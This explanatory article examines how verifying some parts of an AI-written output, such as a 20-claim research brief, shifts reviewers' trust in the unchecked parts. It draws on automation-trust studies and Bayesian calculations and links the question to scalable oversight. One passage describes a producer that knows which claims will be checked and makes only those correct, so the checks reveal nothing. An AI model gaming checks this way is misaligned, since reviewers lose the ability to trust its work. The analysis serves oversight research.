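# How checking one part of an AI output changes trust in the parts left unchecked

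## What does it mean for a check on one part to change trust in the rest?

AI systems write research reports, computer code, project plans and data analyses, which people review before using. Such work is usually a composite output, meaning that it has many parts and each can be right or wrong separately from the others. Reviewers seldom have time to verify every part, so they make a spot check, verifying a few parts closely and judging the whole by the result. A trust spillover is the change this causes in how much they trust the parts they didn't check. Some spillover is reasonable, because a correct part is evidence about the process that also produced the others. Reviewers are over-crediting the unchecked parts when their trust in them rises by more than the checks justify.

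Suppose an AI system writes a research brief containing 20 factual claims, each with a source. A reviewer who has an hour checks 5 of the claims against their sources and finds all 5 correct. This can change how much the reviewer trusts the other 15 claims, but not whether they are true.

The proportions are close to what an automatic tool has achieved on real AI-written work. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI research agents, tested a conservative checker that certified 23% of the claims in a held-out sample, and more than 90% of those certifications were correct. The paper recommends that people review the rest, about three-quarters of the claims.

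### Belief, effort and acceptance

The check may change how the reviewer approaches the other 15 claims in three ways. Their belief may shift, so that a claim they would have given an 80% chance of being true now seems 95% likely. They may put in less effort, skimming the remaining pages, opening no more sources and noticing less. And they may be more willing to accept the claims, passing the brief on or building on it with the 15 as they stand.

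People tend to use the word "trust" for three things: believing the unchecked parts are accurate, checking them less closely, and accepting the output. These often occur together, but they don't have to. A reviewer who runs out of time may accept the brief while thinking no better of claim 14 than before. A tired reviewer may skim without having formed any view about accuracy. Another may decide that the 15 unchecked claims are probably fine and still open every source because the brief is going to a court.

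The difference matters because belief does no harm until somebody acts on it. The harm comes from escaped errors, which are errors still in the brief when the reviewer accepts it. Careless reading often contributes, since a careful reading would have caught some of them.

### Terms from cockpits and control rooms

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on aviation and process control (running plants such as paper mills with automatic controllers), where pilots and operators had to decide when to leave a machine alone and when to take over. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* and defined trust in a way that AI researchers still use. They describe trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the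 machine or accepting what it produces. In their account, beliefs shape trust, trust leads to an intention to rely, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a controller but leave it off because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with their automatic controllers.

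Complacency, in this literature, means watching an automated system less closely than its reliability calls for. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments and concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. For example, a pilot might shut down the engine that a warning system names without reading that engine's gauges. Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, and Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model, based on attention, to explain both.

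When someone reviews the brief, complacency concerns how much effort they put into checking, and automation bias appears when they accept a claim. Trust is closest to belief, but it concerns an agent rather than a claim. A reviewer can therefore trust the AI system in general and still think claim 14 looks wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these concepts, similarly treats trust as a broad impression of a system and reliance as a case-by-case decision.

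### Why a study of one does not settle the others

Trust ratings do not reliably indicate behaviour, though researchers have sometimes written as if they did. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, collected the published correlations between trust and dependence, their word for reliance, and found them low on average, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. A study that finds a spot check raises trust ratings may therefore overstate the check's effect on acceptance.

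Questionnaires about complacency are no better. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The scale's name would suggest that high scorers detect fewer failures.

People who have more of one kind of trust in a system do seem to put less effort into monitoring it. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments and found that people who rated an automated system's performance more highly looked at it less often. Trust in the system's methods, or in the purpose behind it, showed no such link. Five correct claims are information about performance, so a spot check that finds them builds the kind of trust that was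 linked to looking less. However, the finding is a correlation, and it concerns people monitoring a display.

A fact-checking experiment found a difference in how much people checked without a difference in how much they trusted the AI. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave participants claims to judge, along with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and the evidence documents behind it. Some participants also got a written explanation. Those who got none were more likely to open every document (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations). The groups did not differ in their stated trust or in how often they followed the AI's verdict. Whether explanations appeared to have an effect therefore depended on which of these was measured.

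Across all participants in the same paper, higher trust correlated with following the AI more (r = 0.425) and using the evidence less (r = −0.29). But within each of the three groups, the paper reports a negative correlation between trust and following the AI. The groups hardly differed on either measure, so pooling them should not reverse the sign, and one set of numbers is probably a mistake.

Trust can even be low while reliance is high. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions of *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students voiced doubts about AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily. The paper attributes this to social factors, which can keep students from consulting a human expert they trust more.

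Figures on how much people check AI output vary widely, and much of the variation comes from what each study counts:

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* | US survey respondents who say they check at least some of the time | about 75% of those who answered the question |
| Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* | Replies in chat logs that ask for support or dispute the answer | 28.7% of 368,644 replies to something checkable |
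| Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* | Answers with citations where the participant moved the mouse over one to inspect it | 193 of 1,976, or 9.8% |
| Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* | Users of a literature-review tool who say they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking | 22 of 63 |

These results are compatible. A person who checks one answer in ten is among the 75%. The chat logs record what users type, not what they believe or do elsewhere, so someone who opens a search engine and then types "thanks, next question" counts as accepting the answer. The 22 users of the literature-review tool were stating an intention after a short session with it.

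### How specific trust is

How much a check on one part changes trust in the rest depends on whether the reviewer takes it as a test of that part or of the whole system. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for the degree to which a person's trust follows the abilities of a machine's particular functions and modes, rather than the machine as a whole. Plainer names for the high and low ends of that scale are component-specific trust and system-wide trust.

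Suppose 10 of the brief's claims are figures copied from tables and 10 are statements about causes, and the reviewer checks 5 of the figures and finds them correct. With component-specific trust, the reviewer trusts the other 5 figures more, but not the causal claims. With system-wide trust, the reviewer concludes that the AI is good at this and trusts all 15 unchecked claims more. Good calibration, the match between trust and actual ability, does not solve this problem, because a reviewer can correctly believe that about 90% of the brief is true and still trust the causal claims, which contain the errors, as much as the figures.

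Lee and See also suggest how trust can extend from a part to the whole. They sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for), and note that people draw inferences from one to another. Five correct claims are evidence about performance. From them the reviewer may infer something about process, for instance that the system reads its sources before it writes, which would apply to all 20 claims. That inference is sound only to the extent that the same process produced all 20.

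People do not always extend their judgment of one part to the rest. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) observed people checking data-driven articles with an automatic tool. They often trusted the tool's written conclusions while disregarding the broken or badly scaled charts it produced alongside them. This component-specific trust isn't obviously a good thing here. The text deserved some suspicion too, since the tool gave the right label in only 12 of 29 verdicts on misleading claims.

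### Up or down, and whose check

In the brief as described, any spillover is upward, meaning that finding some parts correct raises trust in the others. In downward spillover, finding an error lowers that trust. If one of the 5 checked claims had turned out false, the reviewer might have doubted the 15 unchecked claims too. Upward spillover tends to let errors through, while downward spillover can lead someone to spend hours rechecking sound work or to throw it away.

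Users have described a loss of trust that spreads from one error to other answers. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false output from ChatGPT. Of those who used such systems, 49% said that their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. After seeing an example of an error, one wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure." This person's distrust extended to separate, earlier answers, which is further than from one claim to the next in a single brief. But these are self-reports, and nobody measured the respondents' trust before and after.

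It also matters who did the checking. A reviewer who opened 5 sources knows how carefully they read and why they chose those 5. A green tick or a citation beside a claim shows them only that somebody, or some program, presents the claim as supported. Ding and colleagues had 303 people put their own questions to a chatbot and attached zero, one or five citations to the answers. Some of the citations were random pages taken from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, though less than when they were relevant. Phrases that sound like citations are far more common than links a reader can open. Biswas and Lin found language invoking research, reports or experts in 31.9% of the answers they studied, and an explicit web address in 1.33%.

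Participants who inspected a citation gave the answer lower trust ratings. People who already doubt an answer are more likely to check it, so this does not show that checking lowers trust. A participant in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Comparing reviewers who chose to check with reviewers who did not therefore cannot separate the effect of checking from differences between the reviewers. To measure how a check changes trust in the unchecked parts, an experimenter has to assign who checks what.

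### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI work that people cannot fully check themselves, which can be because there is too much of it or because it is beyond their skill. Researchers have proposed having one AI system criticise another's work, having two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and splitting a large task into pieces small enough for a person to verify. Whatever the method, someone eventually checks part of the output directly and draws a conclusion about the whole. If checking that part distorts their judgement of the rest, the method's results will be distorted too.

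Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define such oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they warn that poor design can create an illusion of human control. A spot check could create that illusion if finding 5 correct claims made the reviewer more confident in the 15 unread ones than the result justifies.

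There is little direct evidence on whether checking one part changes trust in the rest. A decisive study would give reviewers an output with several parts and randomly assign what each reviewer learns about some of them. It would then measure belief, effort and acceptance for the remaining parts, and compare any changes with a known standard for how much change the checks justified. Hardly any study does all of that. Most of the evidence comes from related situations, such as operators watching several gauges, radiologists who have found one abnormality and must look for another, people reading headlines when only some carry warnings, and chatbot users who see a wrong answer and go on to the next question. Some of these situations differ greatly from reviewing the brief. An operator can check a neglected gauge with a glance, whereas a reviewer who wonders about claim 14 has to find the source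 and read it.

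## How far should a correct part raise trust in the others?

The 5 correct claims justify some extra trust in the other 15 because parts of the same brief share causes of error. For example, a system that misread its main source will probably get several claims wrong. Probability theory provides a way to calculate how much trust in the other 15 should rise because of these shared causes.

### The calculation for five correct claims

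Suppose each claim in the brief has the same chance, θ, of being correct. The reviewer doesn't know θ but expects it to be around 0.90, based on experience with similar briefs. A beta distribution, Beta(a, b), can represent this uncertain belief as a curve over the possible values of θ, with a height proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). Its average is a/(a+b), and a and b can be treated as counts of correct and wrong claims already seen. The reviewer here starts with Beta(9, 1), as if they had seen nine correct claims and one wrong one, which gives an average of 0.90.

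The update then goes as follows:

1. The starting curve, Beta(9, 1), has height 9θ⁸.
2. A brief with accuracy θ passes 5 checks with probability θ⁵. Bayes' rule says to multiply the curve by this probability and rescale it. The result is proportional to θ¹³, which is Beta(14, 1), with height 14θ¹³.
3. The chance that the next claim is correct is the average of θ under the new curve, which is 14/15, or about 0.93.

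The reviewer probably cares more about whether the rest of the brief is free of errors. The chance that all 15 remaining claims are correct is the average of θ¹⁵, which is 9/24, or about 0.38, under the starting curve and 14/29, or about 0.48, under the new one. Five correct claims should therefore raise the expected accuracy of each remaining claim by 3 percentage points and the chance that all of them are right by 11 points. Even then, the brief is slightly more likely than not to contain an error.

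Now suppose the reviewer knows that θ is exactly 0.90 and that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. The chance that all 15 unchecked claims are correct is 0.90¹⁵, or about 0.21, both before and after the checks. Finding 5 correct claims gives the reviewer no new information about the process, so any rise in trust is over-crediting. Under Beta(9, 1), the chance was higher even before any checks. The expected number of errors among the 15 claims is 1.5 in both cases, but uncertainty about θ makes errors cluster, so some briefs are nearly perfect and others are poor.

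How much trust should change also depends on how much experience the reviewer already had. Someone with the same 0.90 average but ten times the experience, Beta(90, 10), should raise their estimate only to 0.905. Someone with a tenth of the experience, Beta(0.9, 0.1), should raise it to 0.98. If one of the 5 claims had been wrong, the reviewer with Beta(9, 1) should have lowered their estimate to 13/15, about 0.87, with only a 22% chance that the other 15 were all correct.

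Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the same beta calculation for small tests of language models. The usual formula for a margin of error, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives a margin of zero when every answer in a test is right. A reviewer who applied it to 5 correct claims would conclude with certainty that the whole brief was correct.

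### Shared causes of error

The calculation assumes that errors cluster, and in AI-written text they often do. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 answers that three AI tools gave to questions about documents. Only 12 contained invented or unsupported statements, but those usually contained several, averaging 4 for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If errors had been spread at random and 30% of answers still contained at least one, the faulty answers would have averaged about 1.2 each. The sample is small, and longer answers have room for more errors, but a reviewer who found one such statement would have had good reason to suspect others.

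ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, found a similar pattern in runs of facts. They gave 16 small open models 600 queries, each asking for five facts about one topic. Accuracy on a fact rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% when the four before it were correct, and fell from 45% to 24% after three errors in a row. Half of the topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of correct answers may partly be a sign of a well-known topic. For the reviewer's purposes that hardly matters. A well-known topic is a shared cause too, and it makes the fifth fact more likely to be right whether or not the first four had any influence on it.

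Earlier errors can also cause later ones directly. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, had models replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner under a fixed rule, so the correct answer for each letter didn't depend on the answers before it. They then changed a model's earlier answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and had it produce the next letter again. More errors in the earlier answers made the next one less likely to be correct, and errors across the whole answer mattered about twice as much as errors in the last ten letters.

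Early errors may be less likely to cause later ones in models that reason at length before answering. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the record of a long addition task. Ordinary models, including the largest, then made more mistakes, but reasoning models were unaffected. That removes one reason for errors to occur together, but a misread source or an obscure topic could still make several claims in a brief wrong.

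### Parts that differ in kind

Other causes of error affect only some parts of an output. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects examples from earlier research. In one, letting a language model do its calculations by running program code raised its score on a set of hard arithmetic word problems from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors came from misunderstanding the problem. In another, showing a model the result of running a program helped it fix syntax errors but not logic errors. If a legal memo from a system with a calculation tool has correct arithmetic, the reviewer learns that the tool works, but learns very little about whether the system interpreted the statute properly.

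Even parts that look similar can have separate weaknesses. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that inserting blocks of text into long runs of very simple steps harmed a model's running count far more than its handling of each step. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) imagine a model that answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails on single-variable calculus. A user who had seen the correct answers would naturally but wrongly expect the model to handle the subject in between.

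The correlation between different kinds of error also varies by model. *Lost in Stories* (2026) studied contradictions in long stories written by language models. Different kinds of contradiction were only weakly correlated for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but errors about characters and errors of fact had a correlation of 0.556 for Kimi K2. Finding one kind of detail correct therefore justifies more trust in the other kinds for some models than for others, and a reviewer seldom knows which kind of model wrote the brief.

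A model that Bowyer and colleagues designed for test questions that come in groups covers the cases in between. The test has an overall accuracy θ, and each group has its own accuracy, which varies around θ. The larger a number d is, the closer the groups' accuracies are to θ. Suppose the brief's figures form one group and its causal claims another, and the reviewer starts with Beta(9, 1) for θ. If d is very large, the groups are equally accurate, and 5 correct figures raise the expected accuracy of a causal claim to 14/15, as before. If d is close to zero, each group is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. The 5 figures are then no more evidence about θ than a single figure would be, and the expected accuracy of a causal claim rises only to 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two groups have no causes of error in common, it should stay at 0.9.

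### When the checked parts were the easy ones

Reviewers often check what is quickest to check. A figure copied from a table takes a minute to confirm, while a claim about causes may require reading a whole paper. This habit can mislead them when the claims that are easy to check are also easy for the AI system to get right.

Suppose the brief's 10 copied figures have an expected accuracy of 0.95, which the reviewer could represent as Beta(19, 1), and its 10 causal claims have an expected accuracy of 0.85, or Beta(17, 3). The two groups share no causes of error, and the average over the whole brief is still 0.90. The reviewer checks 5 figures, finds them all correct, and applies the earlier calculation as if those 5 were typical of all 20 items.

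| | Warranted before the checks | Warranted after | What the reviewer believes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the 5 unchecked figures | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Accuracy of the 10 causal claims | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Average accuracy of all 15 | 0.883 | 0.887 | 0.933 |
| Chance that all 15 are correct | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

The checks were accurate and the arithmetic was sound, but the reviewer now thinks the rest of the brief is more than twice as likely to be error-free as it really is. The 15 unchecked claims are slightly less reliable on average than the original 20, because the 5 that the reviewer checked were among the most reliable. Most of the remaining risk is in the causal claims, and the checks revealed nothing about those.

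A reviewer who reads from the top and stops when time runs out may also be checking the most accurate part of the output. In the five-fact queries that ul Islam and colleagues used, accuracy fell steadily from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Amit and colleagues also found that models were more accurate early in an answer than later.

### When the author knew what would be checked

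In the second step of the calculation, the reviewer multiplied the curve by θ⁵ because a careless system would often fail at least one of 5 checks. That reasoning does not hold if whoever produced the brief knew which 5 claims the reviewer would open and made sure they were right. Those claims would then pass whether θ was 0.50 or 0.99, so the correct multiplier is 1. The curve stays at Beta(9, 1), and the chance that the other 15 claims are all correct stays at 0.38.

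A reviewer can end up checking only the claims that the system has already verified, without anyone intending it. For example, a system might verify only the claims it attaches links to, and a reviewer might check only claims with links. The reviewer would then learn almost nothing about the claims without links.

### Witnesses and instruments of unknown reliability

Philosophers have studied the closely related question of how much to believe a witness or an instrument that may be unreliable. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models an instrument that is either perfectly reliable or no better than a random device, and a user who doesn't know which. The user can test the instrument on cases with known answers. For example, an archaeologist with a new dating technique could try it on artefacts with dates carved into them. Correct results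 make it more likely that the technique is reliable, so its other results become more credible too.

Suppose a source is equally likely to be reliable or random, and a random source would assert any given claim half the time. If an unchecked claim had a 50% chance of being true before the source asserted it, the assertion raises that chance to 75%. If a reviewer then confirms one of the source's other claims, the chance rises to 83%, and a second confirmation raises it to 90%. These jumps are larger than those in the brief because the reviewer began with much more doubt about the source.

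Bovens and Hartmann add the condition that the test cases must be "roughly of the same nature" as the case in question, which rules out using correct arithmetic to support a legal interpretation.

Their model also helps explain why easy claims are weak evidence of reliability. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely an unreliable source was to make the same correct claim. If that likelihood is 90%, confirming the claim raises the chance that the source is reliable only from 50% to 53%. If it is 10%, the chance rises from 50% to 91%. Confirming a surprising claim can therefore be better evidence of reliability than confirming an expected one. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, discusses a related effect, in which several independent witnesses can make an implausible report more credible than a plausible one. The parts of an AI-written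 brief are not independent witnesses, so their agreement deserves less weight.

Agreement between two sources can even lower trust in one of them. Bovens and Hartmann consider a user who cannot check a doubtful instrument against known answers, so compares it with a second one. If the second instrument is probably unreliable too, and both give the same improbable result, the user should trust the first one less than before. A reviewer who checks a surprising claim by asking a second chatbot may be in this position.

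Few sources fit the model's assumption that a source is either perfect or random. An AI system that gets 18 out of 20 claims right is neither, yet in this model a single confirmed error would prove it to be random. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the model with one by the philosopher Erik Olsson, in which reliability can take any value from always wrong to always right. Olsson's model suits a brief better. Its rule for updating trust becomes the beta calculation used above when the reviewer is certain that a checked claim is true.

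Merdes and colleagues also separate two ways of learning about a source: comparing its past reports with known outcomes, and judging each report by how well it fits what one already believes. They simulated agents that learned in the second way from ten reports by a single source. Without prior knowledge of how often the hypothesis was true, these agents were hardly more accurate than agents whose trust never changed. They also failed to recognise sources that were systematically wrong, because agents that began with some trust took consistent false reports as confirmation. Comparing a claim with its cited source is learning from outcomes. Reading 5 claims and finding that they sound right is much closer to what the simulated agents did, and the beta calculation does not justify the same rise in trust in that case.

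### A measure of over-crediting

Vafa and colleagues define a belief change in a form that suits this problem. They ask how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly, show the person its answer to another question, and ask again. The difference is the person's update. To decide whether it is too large, one has to subtract the update that the evidence supported:

**Over-crediting = (reviewer's trust after the checks − trust before) − (warranted trust after − warranted trust before)**

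Trust here means the probability the reviewer gives to the unchecked parts being correct. How much it should rise when a checked part is correct depends on what the reviewer could know about how the parts are related and how the checks were chosen. Subtracting this warranted rise from the actual rise gives zero if the reviewer's trust rose by the right amount, and a negative number if it rose too little.

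In the example with the easy figures, the reviewer's estimate for each of the 15 unchecked claims rose by 3.3 points, from 0.90 to 0.933. The warranted rise was 0.3 points, so the over-crediting was 3.0 points. The reviewer's estimate of the chance that all 15 are correct rose by 10.8 points when the warranted rise was 1.0, so the over-crediting there was 9.8 points. A small excess of trust in each claim can therefore become a large one in the whole brief.

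The measure leaves out mistakes that the checks did not cause. The reviewer's final estimate of average accuracy was 4.7 points too high, but 1.7 of those points were there before the checks, because the reviewer had assumed that the 15 claims were as accurate as the full 20. An experiment that measured trust only after the checks would count all 4.7 points as over-crediting.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, show how to estimate the warranted update for a particular person. Before a task, they asked participants how likely the AI was to be correct, and how likely they would think it was after one correct or one incorrect answer. From the replies, the researchers could infer how firmly each person held the starting belief. Someone who says 90% now and 91% after a correct answer is updating as if they had already seen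 about nine cases. The researchers could then calculate how much each new answer should have changed that person's belief and compare this with the actual change.

That works within a single task. Between tasks, Biswas and colleagues assumed that a rational user would not carry over any trust, so any influence of the AI's grammar checking on expectations about its travel planning would be a bias. This seems too strict. Their script set the accuracy of each task separately, but participants did not know that and could reasonably suspect that one AI system's tasks shared some causes of error. To measure over-crediting fairly, an experimenter has to tell participants how the parts are related, or give them a way to find out, before judging how much their trust should have changed.

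## Do people carry trust from one component to another?

People do carry trust from one component of a system to another. How much they carry depends on how alike the components seem and on how the system presents them. In most experiments on this, researchers made one component fail and measured how trust changed in the ones that still worked. There is less evidence about what happens after a success, such as when a reviewer finds 5 claims correct, and much of it comes from newer work on robots and language models.

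### One faulty aid among several gauges

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) asked 36 people to watch two gauges during a simulated drone flight while doing a tracking task. Each gauge had an automated aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to merge their experience of both aids into one estimate of reliability, which is the simplest form of system-wide trust.

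*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) points out that a bad aid makes up half of the system in experiments with only two gauges. Later experiments used more, including *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011), which used four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Giving participants information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but their rates of agreement with each aid still followed a largely system-wide pattern. This makes the pattern harder to defend as sensible caution, since someone who can see each aid's record has little reason to trust one aid less because another made errors.

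An aid can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real fault. Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013), in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, compared the two using eight gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven never erred. Both kinds of failure made people depend less on the seven perfect aids, but false alarms had a larger effect, both on acting when an aid signalled a fault and on leaving a gauge alone when its aid stayed silent. False alarms may spread more distrust because people notice them more easily than misses.

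The clearest effect sizes come from two online surveys by Rice and colleagues about imagined failures. In one, 94 people imagined a four-hour flight, and for some the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. In the other, 120 people imagined a long drive in a rental car, and for some the low-fuel light was faulty. Everyone then rated their trust in five devices, including some unrelated to the fault, such as the landing gear or the antilock brakes. Trust fell even in devices that had not failed. After setting aside variation due to other factors, the failure accounted for 37% of the variation in ratings in the flight survey and 33% in the car survey. Those figures include ratings of the failed device, so they probably overstate the spillover.

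Some of that spillover was reasonable. An airline that lets its oxygen masks malfunction may also be careless with its landing gear, and the participants knew nothing else about the landing gear. But emotion seems to have played a part. People who said they felt more negative when automated devices fail lost more trust in the devices that had not failed, and this trait explained about a fifth of the differences between people in each survey.

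Other experiments have found component-specific trust. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reviews experiments from the early 1990s in which Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. One subsystem occasionally failed, but this did not lower participants' trust in the other two. Those experiments ran over several days, while most studies that found system-wide trust gave people less than an hour with the system, and many also imposed time pressure or a second task. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under such pressure may have little choice but to accept or reject the automation as a whole. If they are right, a hurried reviewer is more likely than an unhurried one to judge a brief as a whole.

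### What averaging does to the weakest part

Nearly all of these experiments measured how much a bad aid lowered trust in good ones. A perfect aid can hardly be over-trusted, so the experiments had little chance of finding upward spillover to perfect aids. But if people form a single estimate of reliability for several aids, they must also trust the bad aid more than its reliability warrants.

In the table, one aid is 70% reliable, the others are perfect, and a person who averages completely trusts every aid at the average reliability of the whole set.

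| Number of aids | Average reliability | Too little trust in each perfect aid | Too much trust in the 70% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 92.5% | 7.5 points | 22.5 points |
| 8 | 96.25% | 3.75 points | 26.25 points |

As the number of good aids grows, averaging lowers trust in each good aid less and raises trust in the bad one more. A brief with 18 sound claims and 2 weak ones resembles the bottom row, so the main danger would be that its reviewer trusts the 2 weak claims too much.

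In the studies that Lopez and colleagues review, the faulty component usually lost more trust than its neighbours did, so people distinguished between the components to some extent rather than averaging completely. The table shows an extreme case, and the experiments on good aids cannot show where people fall between that extreme and fully separate judgments.

### Giving each component its own voice

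Making components look different has not reliably stopped people from carrying trust from one to another. Lopez and colleagues describe an experiment in which one unreliable drone lowered trust in the other three, even though the four differed in colour, size and wing shape. They suspected that people had seen the drones as four varieties of the same thing, so they tried making the components seem like separate agents.

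The 82 participants, all students, set the lighting in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by moving sliders themselves or by handing a room over to a voice assistant. Half of them had a single assistant for all four rooms, and the other half had a separate assistant for each room, with its own name and voice. The lighting worked perfectly in every room for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living room's lighting worked only 60% of the time, and the assistant reported each failure aloud. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage.

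| | Trust before | Trust after | Trials automated before | Trials automated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One voice, living room | 47 | 21 | 35% | 28% |
| One voice, average of other rooms | 46 | 65 | 34% | 51% |
| Four voices, living room | 45 | 24 | 35% | 22% |
| Four voices, average of other rooms | 45 | 42 | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust changed significantly only for the living room. With one voice, it changed for every room, which Lopez and colleagues interpret as system-wide trust. But trust in the three working rooms rose in the one-voice group. Distrust did not spread to those rooms even with a single voice, so the separate voices were not what prevented it from spreading.

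The rise might be a contrast effect, in which the working rooms looked better beside a failing one. Lopez and colleagues note that *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) found something similar when a reliable aid was paired with an unreliable one. Participants may instead have been learning that the working rooms were reliable. Trust of 46 out of 100 was low for lighting that had never failed, and 48 more faultless trials were a good reason to raise it. But the participants with four voices saw the same faultless trials and didn't raise their trust, which counts against learning as the whole explanation. A third group whose living room kept working would have helped to separate the two explanations.

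If the contrast effect holds for spot checks, finding an error could raise trust in the parts left unchecked. A reviewer who finds one bad claim might feel that they have found the only problem.

The experiment also gives little evidence that separate voices change behaviour. After the failures, people automated the living room less and the other rooms more, but the number of voices made no statistically detectable difference to this shift. The averages in the table do differ in the same direction as the trust ratings, so a larger experiment might detect an effect.

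### Similar tasks and harder tasks

People seem to carry trust more readily between tasks that they see as similar. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 32 people, using a real robot doing household tasks and a simulated self-driving car. The robot's tasks involved picking up objects or finding its way around a room, and the car's involved parking or driving manoeuvres. Participants first sorted the tasks by kind and difficulty, then watched the machine either succeed at two tasks from the same group or fail at both. Before and after watching, they rated from 1 to 7 how far they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

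For the household robot, people's trust in an unseen task of the same kind ended up 0.28 points away from their trust in the tasks they had watched, compared with 1.78 points for a task of the other kind. Ratings also changed more for tasks of the same kind. Soh and colleagues conclude that some trust carried over even to the other kind, because those ratings changed by more than zero on average. This test is weak because they counted every change as positive, whichever direction it took, so people who wavered between two ratings would also have produced an average above zero.

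After people watched the car succeed, their trust also seemed to carry over more easily to simpler tasks than to harder ones. Their trust in the car for an easier task differed by 1.25 points from their trust in it for the task they had seen, compared with 2.43 points for a harder task. But people presumably trusted the car less with harder tasks to begin with, which would widen the gap even if trust carried over equally. After failures the pattern appeared to reverse, but the result was not statistically clear. One participant reasoned that a robot that could not get around a stationary object would not manage to follow a moving one.

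A general questionnaire about trust in the robot missed much of this. Its scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with people's trust in the robot on tasks of the same kind and difficulty as the ones they had watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 on tasks of a different kind. An experimenter who asks reviewers how much they trust "the AI" after a spot check could miss a difference between their trust in its figures and in its causal claims.

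These habits are roughly what the Bayesian standard recommends. They would keep a reviewer who had checked only copied figures from trusting causal claims too much, but only if the reviewer knew which parts are alike and which are hard. People can judge this fairly well for a robot arm, because tasks that look awkward usually are, but it can be much less obvious which tasks are hard for a language model.

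### What people infer from a language model's answer

Vafa and colleagues studied these inferences about language models. Their "human generalization function" gives the probability that a person assigns to a model answering one question correctly, after the person has seen its answer to another. They collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 kinds of test, including law, arithmetic, moral philosophy and logic puzzles.

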